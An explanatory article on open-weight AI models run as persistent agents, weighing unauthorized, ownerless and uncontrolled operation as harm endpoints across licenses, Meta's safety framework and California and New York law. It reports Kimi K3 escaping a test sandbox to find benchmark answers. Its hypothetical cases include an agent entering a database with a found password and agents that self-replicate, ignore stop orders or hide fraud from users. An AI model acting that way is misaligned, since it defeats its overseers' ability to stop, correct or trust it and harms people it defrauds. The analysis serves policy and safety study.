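# Unauthorized and ownerless operation of open-weight AI models as a harm endpoint

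## Open weights, AI agents and harm endpoints

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses control over it. Other people can connect the model to a web browser, an email account or a payment wallet and leave it working toward a goal for days. Such a system may run without the developer's permission. It may also run with nobody in charge, or with somebody in charge whom outsiders cannot find. Whether either situation is already a harm, or only makes harm more likely, is an open question in AI safety. The answer affects what testers look for and when authorities step in.

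### Weights and their release

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions or trillions of them. A developer that keeps the weights private sells access to the model through an app or an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can monitor and limit those requests, and close the account of a customer who misuses the model. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, outside these controls.

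People often call open-weight releases "open source", which overstates what they contain. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. These omissions hinder anyone trying to rebuild a model from scratch, but they make little difference to someone who only wants to run it.

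In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered it through its own apps and API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it at 337 on a common capability index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model. A closed model had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, so the model anyone could download in December was roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling in September.

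Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot made it by further training Kimi K3, which is the same size and whose files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models (Willison, 2026). An external hard drive can hold that much, but running the model is harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Smaller models need far less of both. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten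 most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw it, because every download is a complete copy that works whatever happens to the original. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, explain that deleting a model's page from a hosting site can deter many casual users, but anyone who has stored the files can still pass them on. For example, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* is another account's copy of an earlier Kimi model, with its license, instructions and weights in 62 pieces. If Moonshot deleted its own page, that copy would remain. Flaws are also harder to fix, because an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch, while the host of a closed model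 can fix a flaw for every user at once.

Tse and colleagues write that the developer of an open-weight model also can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Copies of the model diverge as people modify them. Once a skilled team has removed the model's trained refusals and republished the result, people with no skill can download that version.

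The developer can therefore act only before release. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot's own figures, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), suggest that this had a modest effect. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%, so removing the material eliminated less than a fifth of the improvement over K3.

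### How an agent works and what makes it persist

A model receives text, returns text and then does nothing until it receives more text. An agent is a model plus an ordinary program that turns some of the model's text into actions. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a command line and an email account. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks its next step. This loop may run thousands of times before the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. An agent's operator is the person or organization that starts it and sets its goal, tools and accounts.

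To keep going for long, an agent needs saved notes and a timer as well as the loop. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (about a million tokens, or word fragments, for K3.1 Pro) and keeps nothing when a session ends, so the program saves notes to files on what the agent has tried, what it still has to do, and which passwords it has. A timer restarts the loop, for example every hour or after a crash, and the model reads the notes and continues from there.

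A persistent agent is one that keeps running for days or longer without a new instruction from a person. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged long-term autonomous operation infeasible, because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Later reports weaken that judgment. By September, Mozilla reported that closed models could complete tasks that take a skilled person eight to twelve hours, and estimated that open models reach the same task length about four months later. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes a 48-hour run in which Kimi K3 designed a prototype chip and verified it in simulation without human intervention. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes an internal test in which K3.1 Pro worked on a simulator of human walking through 167 missions and 420 reviews. The simulated figure at first collapsed within seconds and later walked for 11.2 seconds.

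Both of those runs had a natural end, but a goal such as "earn money" or "keep this account active" does not. An agent with such a goal can persist even on a mediocre model. If it runs once an hour to answer messages, for example, it only has to complete short tasks. It mostly needs things outside the model: a machine, working passwords, and someone or something to pay the bill.

Open weights change who can stop an AI agent. A developer can stop an agent that depends on its closed model by closing the account behind it. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, only someone with control over the machine can stop it, and that is usually not the developer.

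### What a harm endpoint decides

A threat model describes who or what might cause damage, through which steps, and to whom. Its harm endpoint is the outcome that the analyst counts as the harm, and the point where the account ends. Clinical trials also require a choice of endpoint. A trial of a heart drug can count heart attacks, which may take years to occur, or measure changes in blood pressure, which appear within weeks but only stand in for what patients care about.

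The choice of harm endpoint affects what testers measure, what gets reported and when developers act. Testers measure whether a model can copy itself to another server if that is the endpoint, but look for losses if the endpoint is stolen money. Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as documenting cases in which AI has directly or indirectly caused harm, so whoever files the reports must first decide what counts as harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. A developer whose model crosses a red line before release suspends the release, while a yellow line still allows a restricted or gradual one.

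Unauthorized operation is a natural harm endpoint for closed models. Only the developer and its partners should hold the weights, so a copy on anyone else's server is evidence of theft or a leak. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The developer of an open-weight model intends for strangers to have copies, so finding one on a stranger's server gives an investigator almost no information.

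There are four candidates for an endpoint that could apply to open weights:

- Operation without developer authorization: the agent runs in a way that the developer has not permitted by contract, license or direct approval.
- Operation outside anyone's control: nobody can stop or redirect the agent. Laws and safety reports discuss this as loss of control, though their definitions differ.
- Operation without a responsible human, or ownerless operation: there is no person or organization whom others can identify, who can stop the agent, and who has to answer for it.
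- Completed damage: somebody has lost money, data, health or something else of value.

An invented case shows how far apart they can lie.

| Day | Event | Endpoint reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer publishes a model's weights on terms that forbid deception. | None |
| 10 | A freelancer rents a server, sets up the model as an agent with an email account and a wallet, and tells it to find clients while posing as a human recruiter. | Operation without developer authorization |
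| 40 | The freelancer dies. The agent keeps paying for the server from the wallet. | Operation without a responsible human |
| 60 | The agent copies itself to machines in several countries, and nobody can find them all. | Operation outside anyone's control |
| 75 | A small firm pays a false invoice that the agent sent. | Completed damage |

On day 40 the agent has no owner but can still be controlled, because the hosting company could switch off the server. However, the company did not choose the agent's goal and does not know that the agent exists. An analyst who sets the harm endpoint at day 10 has 65 days to prevent the firm's loss, but must also deal with every harmless agent whose operator broke a term of release. If the endpoint is day 75 instead, the case is clear, but it is too late to prevent the loss.

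The endpoints can also occur in a different order. If the freelancer had ordered the false invoice on day 11, the damage would have occurred while a living person was directing the agent and could have stopped it. If the developer's terms had permitted every use, the case would never have reached the authorization endpoint.

Researchers have not yet settled where loss of control begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists clear, operationalizable red lines for it among the work still to do. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That position is reasonable on how likely an AI system is to slip out of control, but it does not help much with an agent already running on somebody else's machine,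 since they also say that the developer cannot retract the model in that case.

### Four questions to ask of each case

When a customer runs an agent on a closed model, the facts that determine responsibility usually occur together. The developer permits the use by keeping the account open, the customer directs the agent, either can stop it, and the billing records show whom to pursue if something goes wrong. With open weights, some of these facts can hold without the others, so it helps to ask separately who permitted the use, who directs the agent, who can stop it, and who answers for it.

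Permission can come from several parties. A developer may permit someone to run a model, a computer's owner may permit someone to use the machine, and a website's operator may allow automated visitors. Bengio and colleagues instead use "permissions" to mean an AI system's authorizations to take specific actions, such as executing code, starting a payment or opening an account. An agent can have one kind of permission and lack the others; for example, it may run on a hijacked server while complying with every term of its model's license.

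An operator's direction of a model is a matter of degree, since an operator who sets the goal may not control the steps. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and found a benchmark's answers online. The testers chose the task but not that way of doing it.

People who play no other part in the case, such as a hosting company or whoever controls the building's electricity, may be able to stop an agent, but that ability is of little use if they do not know the agent is there. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both consider it unsettled who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

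On day 40 of the invented case, the developer has not permitted the use, nobody directs the agent, the hosting company can stop it, and nobody is accountable for it. Suppose instead that the freelancer is alive and in hiding. Then the freelancer directs the agent, can stop it at any time, and would be held accountable for it if found. The agent's emails and payments could look the same in both cases.

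## What a developer can authorize after releasing the weights

A developer's only agreement with most of the people who run its published weights is the license, which sets the terms for copying, changing and using them. Operation without developer authorization can work as a harm endpoint only if licenses separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, but license drafters have mostly cared about revenue and attribution.

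### What the licenses permit and forbid

Moonshot AI released the Kimi K3 weights in July 2026 under a license that lets "any person" with a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes running, modifying and selling it. Users must still keep the copyright notice and obey the law. A company that sells access to the model, and that together with its affiliates takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither business condition applies to purely internal use. The license has no terms on agents, human supervision or how long the model may run, and none that let Moonshot withdraw its permission.

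There is also little reason to think that Moonshot would object to persistent agents. TechNode reports that Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, to be better at long-running agent tasks, among other things.

Moonshot has tightened its terms over time, mainly for commercial use. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares them with the July 2025 terms for Kimi K2, which were the MIT license, a short and permissive software license, plus the requirement to display the name. The lawful-use condition and the separate agreement for companies selling access are new. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold. Reselling Kimi K3 from an ordinary cloud platform without signing that agreement is therefore the easiest way to run it without the developer's authorization, and an analyst who treats unauthorized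 operation as the harm would have to count such cases.

Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, another standard software license. Özcan and colleagues note that such licenses mainly deal with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications. Apache 2.0 also makes its copyright grant irrevocable, so Alibaba could not withdraw permission even from someone who used Qwen3 for fraud.

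Meta's 2024 license for Llama 3.1 is stricter. It bans certain uses, including military use and presenting the model's output as the work of a human. Meta may end the license of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model.

These differences matter for the invented freelancer who told an agent to pose as a human recruiter.

| License | Limits on harmful use | Limits on autonomous use | Can the developer withdraw permission? | Does the fake recruiter break the terms? |
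|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Use must be lawful | None | No clause on it | Only if the pose is illegal |
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) | None | None | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | List of banned uses | None | Yes, after a breach | Yes |

The agent does the same thing to the same people in each row, but whether it reaches the authorization endpoint depends on which model the freelancer happened to download.

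A common license would remove that difference. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) presents one designed for AI models, which the foundation developed with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. The foundation objected that existing licenses either did not suit models or excluded some groups of users or uses. Amazon nevertheless released its Ergo model in December 2026 under its own license, which The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) lists among the tradeoffs for businesses. Because licenses still differ, anyone checking whether an agent has the developer's permission must first find out which model it runs on, and the agent's emails and payments may not reveal that.

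Licenses are also written for someone who can accept them. The Open Model Agreement from the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) binds anyone who uses, copies, modifies or distributes a model under it. Another NVIDIA license defines "You" as an individual or legal entity exercising its permissions, and Moonshot uses the word "person". An AI agent is neither a person nor a legal entity. After the freelancer dies, the agent keeps using the model, but the person who accepted the terms can no longer follow or break them. If the agent then copies the weights to another machine, it is hard to say who has obtained that copy. None of these licenses bans ownerless operation, probably because their drafters did not consider it.

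Even when someone clearly breaches the license, the developer gains only a legal claim, which it can't pursue without an identifiable defendant. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the license. They conclude that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions. License terms work best against identifiable companies with assets and a reputation, which Moonshot's revenue thresholds target, but do little against a hidden operator.

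### When someone else hosts the model

The provider of a hosted closed model has much more control, because it can watch how customers use the model and close their accounts. It also decides when to update the model, as Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, points out in his dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control*. It can change its terms for future use, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can attach new terms only to its next release.

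Many people who use open-weight models rent access to them, because running the largest ones takes expensive hardware. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The provider hosting the model, rather than its developer, can close a customer's account.

Hosts add their own rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models, and *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that these may carry additional terms or the seller's own license. Customers are also responsible for following the licenses of any software they run. In its general service terms, AWS has required customers to give it information it can use to verify their compliance, and to help it identify the source of a problem. These powers would help someone investigating an agent, but Moonshot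 has no equivalent for a downloaded copy of K3.

Overlapping terms can make it hard for a customer to tell exactly whose permission covers what. NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial of Kimi K3 on its own servers. NVIDIA's terms of service govern the trial, and its Open Model Agreement governs use of the model. The same page also lists a "Modified MIT License", a name Moonshot dropped with K3.

A host can stop an agent on its own servers but cannot keep the operator from moving elsewhere. According to Interconnected, anyone with enough computing power can run K3 "without interacting with its maker". Some capable models now run on desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and agentic work that runs on Apple's Mac Studio. An operator who owns such a machine can keep the model running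 without the developer or a host.

Developers present this independence as a benefit. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo's weights because customers said open weights put them in control of their AI. That control is a good reason for a hospital or a bank to choose such a model, but it also makes a badly run agent hard to stop.

### Five layers of permission

A model's license covers one of several permissions an agent may need. Buytaert gives the example of a coding agent whose model writes a command for a database. Whether the command can run depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and on what the computer, network and database allow.

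Suppose a travel agency employee downloads a Qwen3 model, installs it as an agent on an office computer with the owner's agreement, and tells it to collect hotel prices. The agency pays for an account with a booking service, which allows automated searches. While searching, the agent finds a password that a hotel chain's programmer left in public code. It uses the password to log in to the chain's internal database and copies the discounts offered to large customers.

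| Permission | Who gives it | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| To use the model | The developer, Alibaba | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| To do the task | The operator, the employee | Yes for collecting prices; the employee never mentioned passwords |
| To use the computer | Its owner, the agency | Yes |
| To use the account | The booking service | Yes |
| To enter the database | The target, the hotel chain | No |

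Alibaba has no complaint here, because the agent has a valid license for its model. The hotel chain can clearly object that the agent entered its database without permission.

If the employee had used Kimi K3 instead, illegal access to the database would also break Moonshot's condition that use must be lawful. Moonshot's permission would then depend on whether the agent's access was legal, and that would depend largely on whether the hotel chain allowed it. An investigator would have to settle that question first, and would then learn nothing more from the license. By contrast, the cloud company selling Kimi K3 without a contract lacks Moonshot's permission, even though its customers' agents may have every other permission they need.

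The operator's permission is the hardest to determine, because people give agents goals and leave the steps open. The employee wanted prices but might object to how the agent got them. An operator can set limits in advance by restricting the agent's tools or requiring a person's approval before it logs in anywhere new. If the operator did neither, others can only guess what the instruction was meant to cover.

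Withdrawing these permissions also has different effects. The hotel chain can change the password, the booking service can close the account, and the agency can switch off the computer. Each step immediately blocks the agent, at least in part. But if a developer terminates a license, the model on the operator's disk keeps working.

### Loss of control in Meta's safety framework

Beyond what the law requires, a developer can set its own rules for deciding what to release. Meta has written rules on loss of control and has recently released an open-weight model. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes how the company handles catastrophic risks. The second version, dated April 2026, added loss of control to the risks it covers, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

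Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with potentially significant effects in the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The agent in the invented case does not meet this definition on day 40, when the freelancer has died but the hosting company could still switch off the server. It might meet the definition on day 60, when its copies have spread beyond anyone's reach. An agent with a hidden operator does not meet it as long as the operator can stop the agent.

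Meta's tests look for the failure of two means of control: evaluating a model's safety before deployment and monitoring its behavior in operation. Meta chose this endpoint, which comes before completed damage, because it assumes that an AI system that had stopped working as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm. It does not try to list the damage that could follow, much of which it considers unforeseeable.

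The tests have two stages. Meta begins by checking, among other things, whether a model can:

- consistently finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more;
- deliberately perform differently on safety and capability tests;
- carry out a competing side task without doing its main task much worse.

A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests, such as tests of whether it can do a senior engineer's research or evade a monitoring system. Meta also measures what a model tends to do. If a model could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, Meta may deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". In the first version of the framework, the rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release".

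For an open release, Meta assumes that adversaries will be able to retrain the model. Meta may remove the model's refusals itself, and it trains the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable others could make it. This is sensible because a test of the unmodified model would only show how it behaves for people who don't modify it.

The part about monitoring fits open weights much less well. Meta's scenarios concern an AI system that disables its monitors or learns to evade them. On a stranger's computer there may be no monitor, and any monitor there belongs to the operator. Many of the safeguards that the framework mentions for cyber risks, including rate limits, abuse monitoring and identity controls, also work only if someone runs the model as a service.

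The framework lists autonomous replication and the acquisition of money or computing power only as "emerging" scenarios, for which Meta considers the available tests too immature. Meta expects to need new monitoring systems to assess them, including ones that analyze how its models are used inside the company. These scenarios are the closest to an ownerless agent, and for an open-weight model they would occur on other people's machines. The framework contains no procedure for recalling weights. After a major incident, Meta would update its published risk report on the model, which could inform the next release but would not affect existing copies.

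Meta's release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 illustrates what a developer can still decide. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the framework's thresholds. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are ordinary methods for adapting a model to a new job but can also undo its safety training. Meta's firmest decision was to keep a different, more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

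### Does responsibility follow control?

Buytaert argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Although a developer can do little after release, it is still responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. The operator of a website that distributes the weights is responsible for how it checks files and what it tells users about a model's origin. Whoever builds an agent is responsible for its tools, its permissions and which actions need human approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Several of them may be responsible for the same incident, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it.

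Buytaert once wanted an agency that would approve software as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify their vehicles, drivers need a license, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is a good model for a company that hosts agents, because such a company deals with its customers and can refuse them. The comparison fits a developer of open weights less well, because the developer never deals with the customer.

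Buytaert himself raises the strongest objection, which is that release is effectively irreversible. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, everyone could lose meaningful control over it once it was published. He would therefore let a government block a release, but only on clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similarly systemic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made such harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

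A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues had put the burden of proof on those who want to publish a model. They would allow publication only when there is credible evidence that the model's risks can be effectively mitigated, and they warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Unlike Buytaert's rule, theirs does not let a developer publish a model when nobody knows how dangerous it is.

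Buytaert's principle is also hard to apply to ownerless agents. He writes, "Open weights do not eliminate control. They distribute it". That is true when somebody sets up an agent, but it may stop being true if the operator dies, loses the password or deliberately gives up the ability to intervene. The principle still helps assign blame by identifying who made the earlier choices, but it doesn't identify anyone who can stop the agent now.

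A more pessimistic argument starts from AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if its goals may be bad. Most of this work assumes that whoever runs the model wants to keep control of it and will take at least basic precautions. With open weights, nobody can guarantee that. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but anyone repeating the experiment today could download a far more capable model.

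Many safety researchers have worried less about this risk because the leading companies' closed models are ahead of open ones. They expect those companies to encounter dangerous behavior first and warn everyone else in time. Pessimists doubt each step. A company might keep quiet to protect its business, and researchers do not agree on what evidence should count as a serious warning. Even after a warning, other developers might keep publishing weights, and one capable open model is enough to create the risk. A ban on publishing weights would have to work worldwide and despite leaks. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with selected researchers in 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later.

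There would also be little time to act. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap was about three months in December 2026, by Raschka's comparison. Governments have rarely reached an agreement that quickly, let alone enforced one.

Control researchers have two replies. One is that their field has to assume an operator who wants to reduce risk, because techniques for reducing it are useful to no one else. Studying these techniques does not imply a belief that every developer will adopt them. This reply answers the charge of naivety but does not address the problem of careless operators.

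The other reply is that careful developers help even if careless ones exist, especially if the careful ones have the most powerful models. Their AI systems could defend against attacks from uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research. This addresses the fear that one runaway agent would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but how well it does so depends on how far ahead the defenders are, and a three-month lead is not much of an advantage. The reply is also weaker for smaller harms. A well-controlled model at a leading company will not protect a small firm from a false invoice unless the firm or its bank uses something like it to check incoming mail.

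## Loss of control in Californian, New York and European rules

Legislators, much like AI control researchers, have assumed that somebody wants to keep control of the AI system. Their rules place most duties on developers and are poorly suited to cases where a stranger runs a downloaded model.

Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model and sets it up as an agent on a rented server, with an email address and a payment account. The hobbyist tells it to buy and sell collectible cards online and pay for the server out of the profits. After four months the hobbyist loses interest and stops reading its messages, but the agent keeps trading. The hobbyist still has the password and could switch it off in a minute.

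### Which models and developers California covers

California enacted SB 53, its law on advanced AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to people and companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

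The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters in use at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Since K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, Moonshot would have needed roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion in 2025. The estimate is inconclusive because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which counts toward the threshold. If K3.1 Pro is below the threshold, SB 53 only encourages Moonshot to report incidents involving it. The legislature noted that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

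Publishing the weights of a model above the threshold counts as deployment under SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The report must list any general restrictions on use and include a way to contact the developer. The developer's duty to describe how it secures model weights covers only "unreleased" weights.

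The hobbyist has no duties under SB 53, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, far more computing power than it takes to cheaply adapt a downloaded model. New York's law has the same definition, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models.

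### Unsupervised crime and evasion

SB 53 sets its harm endpoint at very large damage. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

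- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in carrying out a cyberattack, or in doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

An agent that merely runs unsupervised is therefore not a catastrophic risk. Suppose the card-trading agent starts taking payment for cards it does not have. Nobody is supervising it, and a human who did the same would be committing theft by false pretense, which the law expressly includes. But if each buyer lost $100, the agent would have to cheat more than ten million buyers in one incident to pass the threshold.

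SB 53 does not define "meaningful". It would be odd to call it oversight when the hobbyist could step in at any time but never looks. A hidden operator who reads the agent's messages every morning and approves its sales does supervise it, so the same fraud would fall outside the clause. This makes some sense, because police can prosecute that operator under ordinary criminal law if they can find them. However, a cheated buyer cannot tell whether the clause applies.

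The evasion clause works best for closed models, where the developer and the user each have some control that the model might evade. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over a stranger's copy, so that copy has no developer control to evade. The refusals a developer trains into a model are arguably a form of control that is copied with the weights, but a person usually removes them, and the clause concerns what the model does.

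Without the words "or user", the evasion clause would cover almost no cases involving open-weight models. If a hobbyist tells an agent to stop and it moves to another server instead, it has evaded its user's control, even though the developer was never involved.

SB 53's clause on evading the control of a developer or user does very little when the user wants the agent to operate without control. Suppose a hobbyist had told an agent on its first day to copy itself, hide the copies and ignore any later order to stop. An agent that does this is following its user's instructions. If the hobbyist later regrets the decision and the agent ignores a new order to stop, a court could decide that it is evading the user's control or that it is obeying the earlier instructions. If the hobbyist never regrets it, the agent is not evading anyone the clause mentions, even though nobody can stop it. A hosting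 company or police force that tries and fails to shut the agent down is neither its developer nor, in the ordinary sense, its user. SB 53 does not define "user", so a court might interpret the word more broadly, but the clause would be clearer if it covered evasion of anyone entitled to stop the model.

The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An agent is always a model combined with other software, so a developer could blame the operator's program. That defense would be weak in the card fraud, where the model itself produced the decision to take the money.

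### What developers must report

Developers have to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", of which SB 53 recognizes four kinds.

| Incident | Must harm occur? | Could a stranger's copy of an open-weight model be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of the weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | Rarely, because the developer lets anyone download the weights and usually modify them |
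| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes, at the scale of the definition | Yes |
| Loss of control, which the law does not define | Yes, death or bodily injury | Yes |
| The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardly, because the developer has no controls or monitoring there |

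Of these, only deception can serve as an early warning, and the legislature left the words "or user" out of that provision. If the card-trading agent hides its frauds from the hobbyist, the one person who could stop it, the law does not count that as an incident.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have covered more incidents. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. This spares developers from reporting every leak or scare, but it also means that reports in those categories come too late to prevent the harm.

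A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer of an open-weight model may never discover the incident. Members of the public can also send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are probably more useful for downloaded models. A cheated card buyer could file one, but would have to explain why the case qualified as a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

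### How New York's law changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used an endpoint much closer to unauthorized operation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains that version, which required developers to report "safety incidents", including "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". An incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

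The original act left open whose authorization mattered. If it was the developer's, the model's license would again have determined whether a fraud counted as unauthorized use. The clause on unrequested behavior avoided that problem because it depended on what the user had asked for. It would not have covered the forgotten card-trading agent while it was still doing what the hobbyist requested, but it might have covered the agent once it began cheating buyers. The original act also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

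The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed all of this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the old definitions with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The evasion clause is the same word for word, so an agent whose user wants it to operate without control poses the same difficulty in both states. In the act, the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk applies to the incident in which a model deceives its developer. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes the evasion clause as covering evasion only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which may give some readers the impression that New York's version is narrower.

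The California and New York laws differ mainly in procedure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. New York also requires large developers to file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contact people. The resulting register identifies developers but not who is running an agent.

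The RAISE Act covers frontier models that are "operating in whole or in part in New York State", which could include a hobbyist's copy on a server in Brooklyn, but its duties fall on the developer. One provision allows penalties against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement. Since the act requires a statement only from large developers, the hobbyist could be fined only under a strained reading.

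Under Hochul's memo on signing the original act, if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge with respect to that incident" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) took this to mean that developers could qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties controlled.

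That sentence does not appear in the amended act. The nearest provision lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. The original act had an almost identical provision, so the amendment did not add it to carry out the governor's promise. The provision also concerns how a developer can respond to an accusation, whereas the memo was about admitting ignorance in a report.

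The omission probably makes little practical difference. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can add that it does not know who modified the model or who was running it. The greater obstacle is that a developer that cannot observe a stranger's copy may never learn enough to trigger the 72-hour reporting period.

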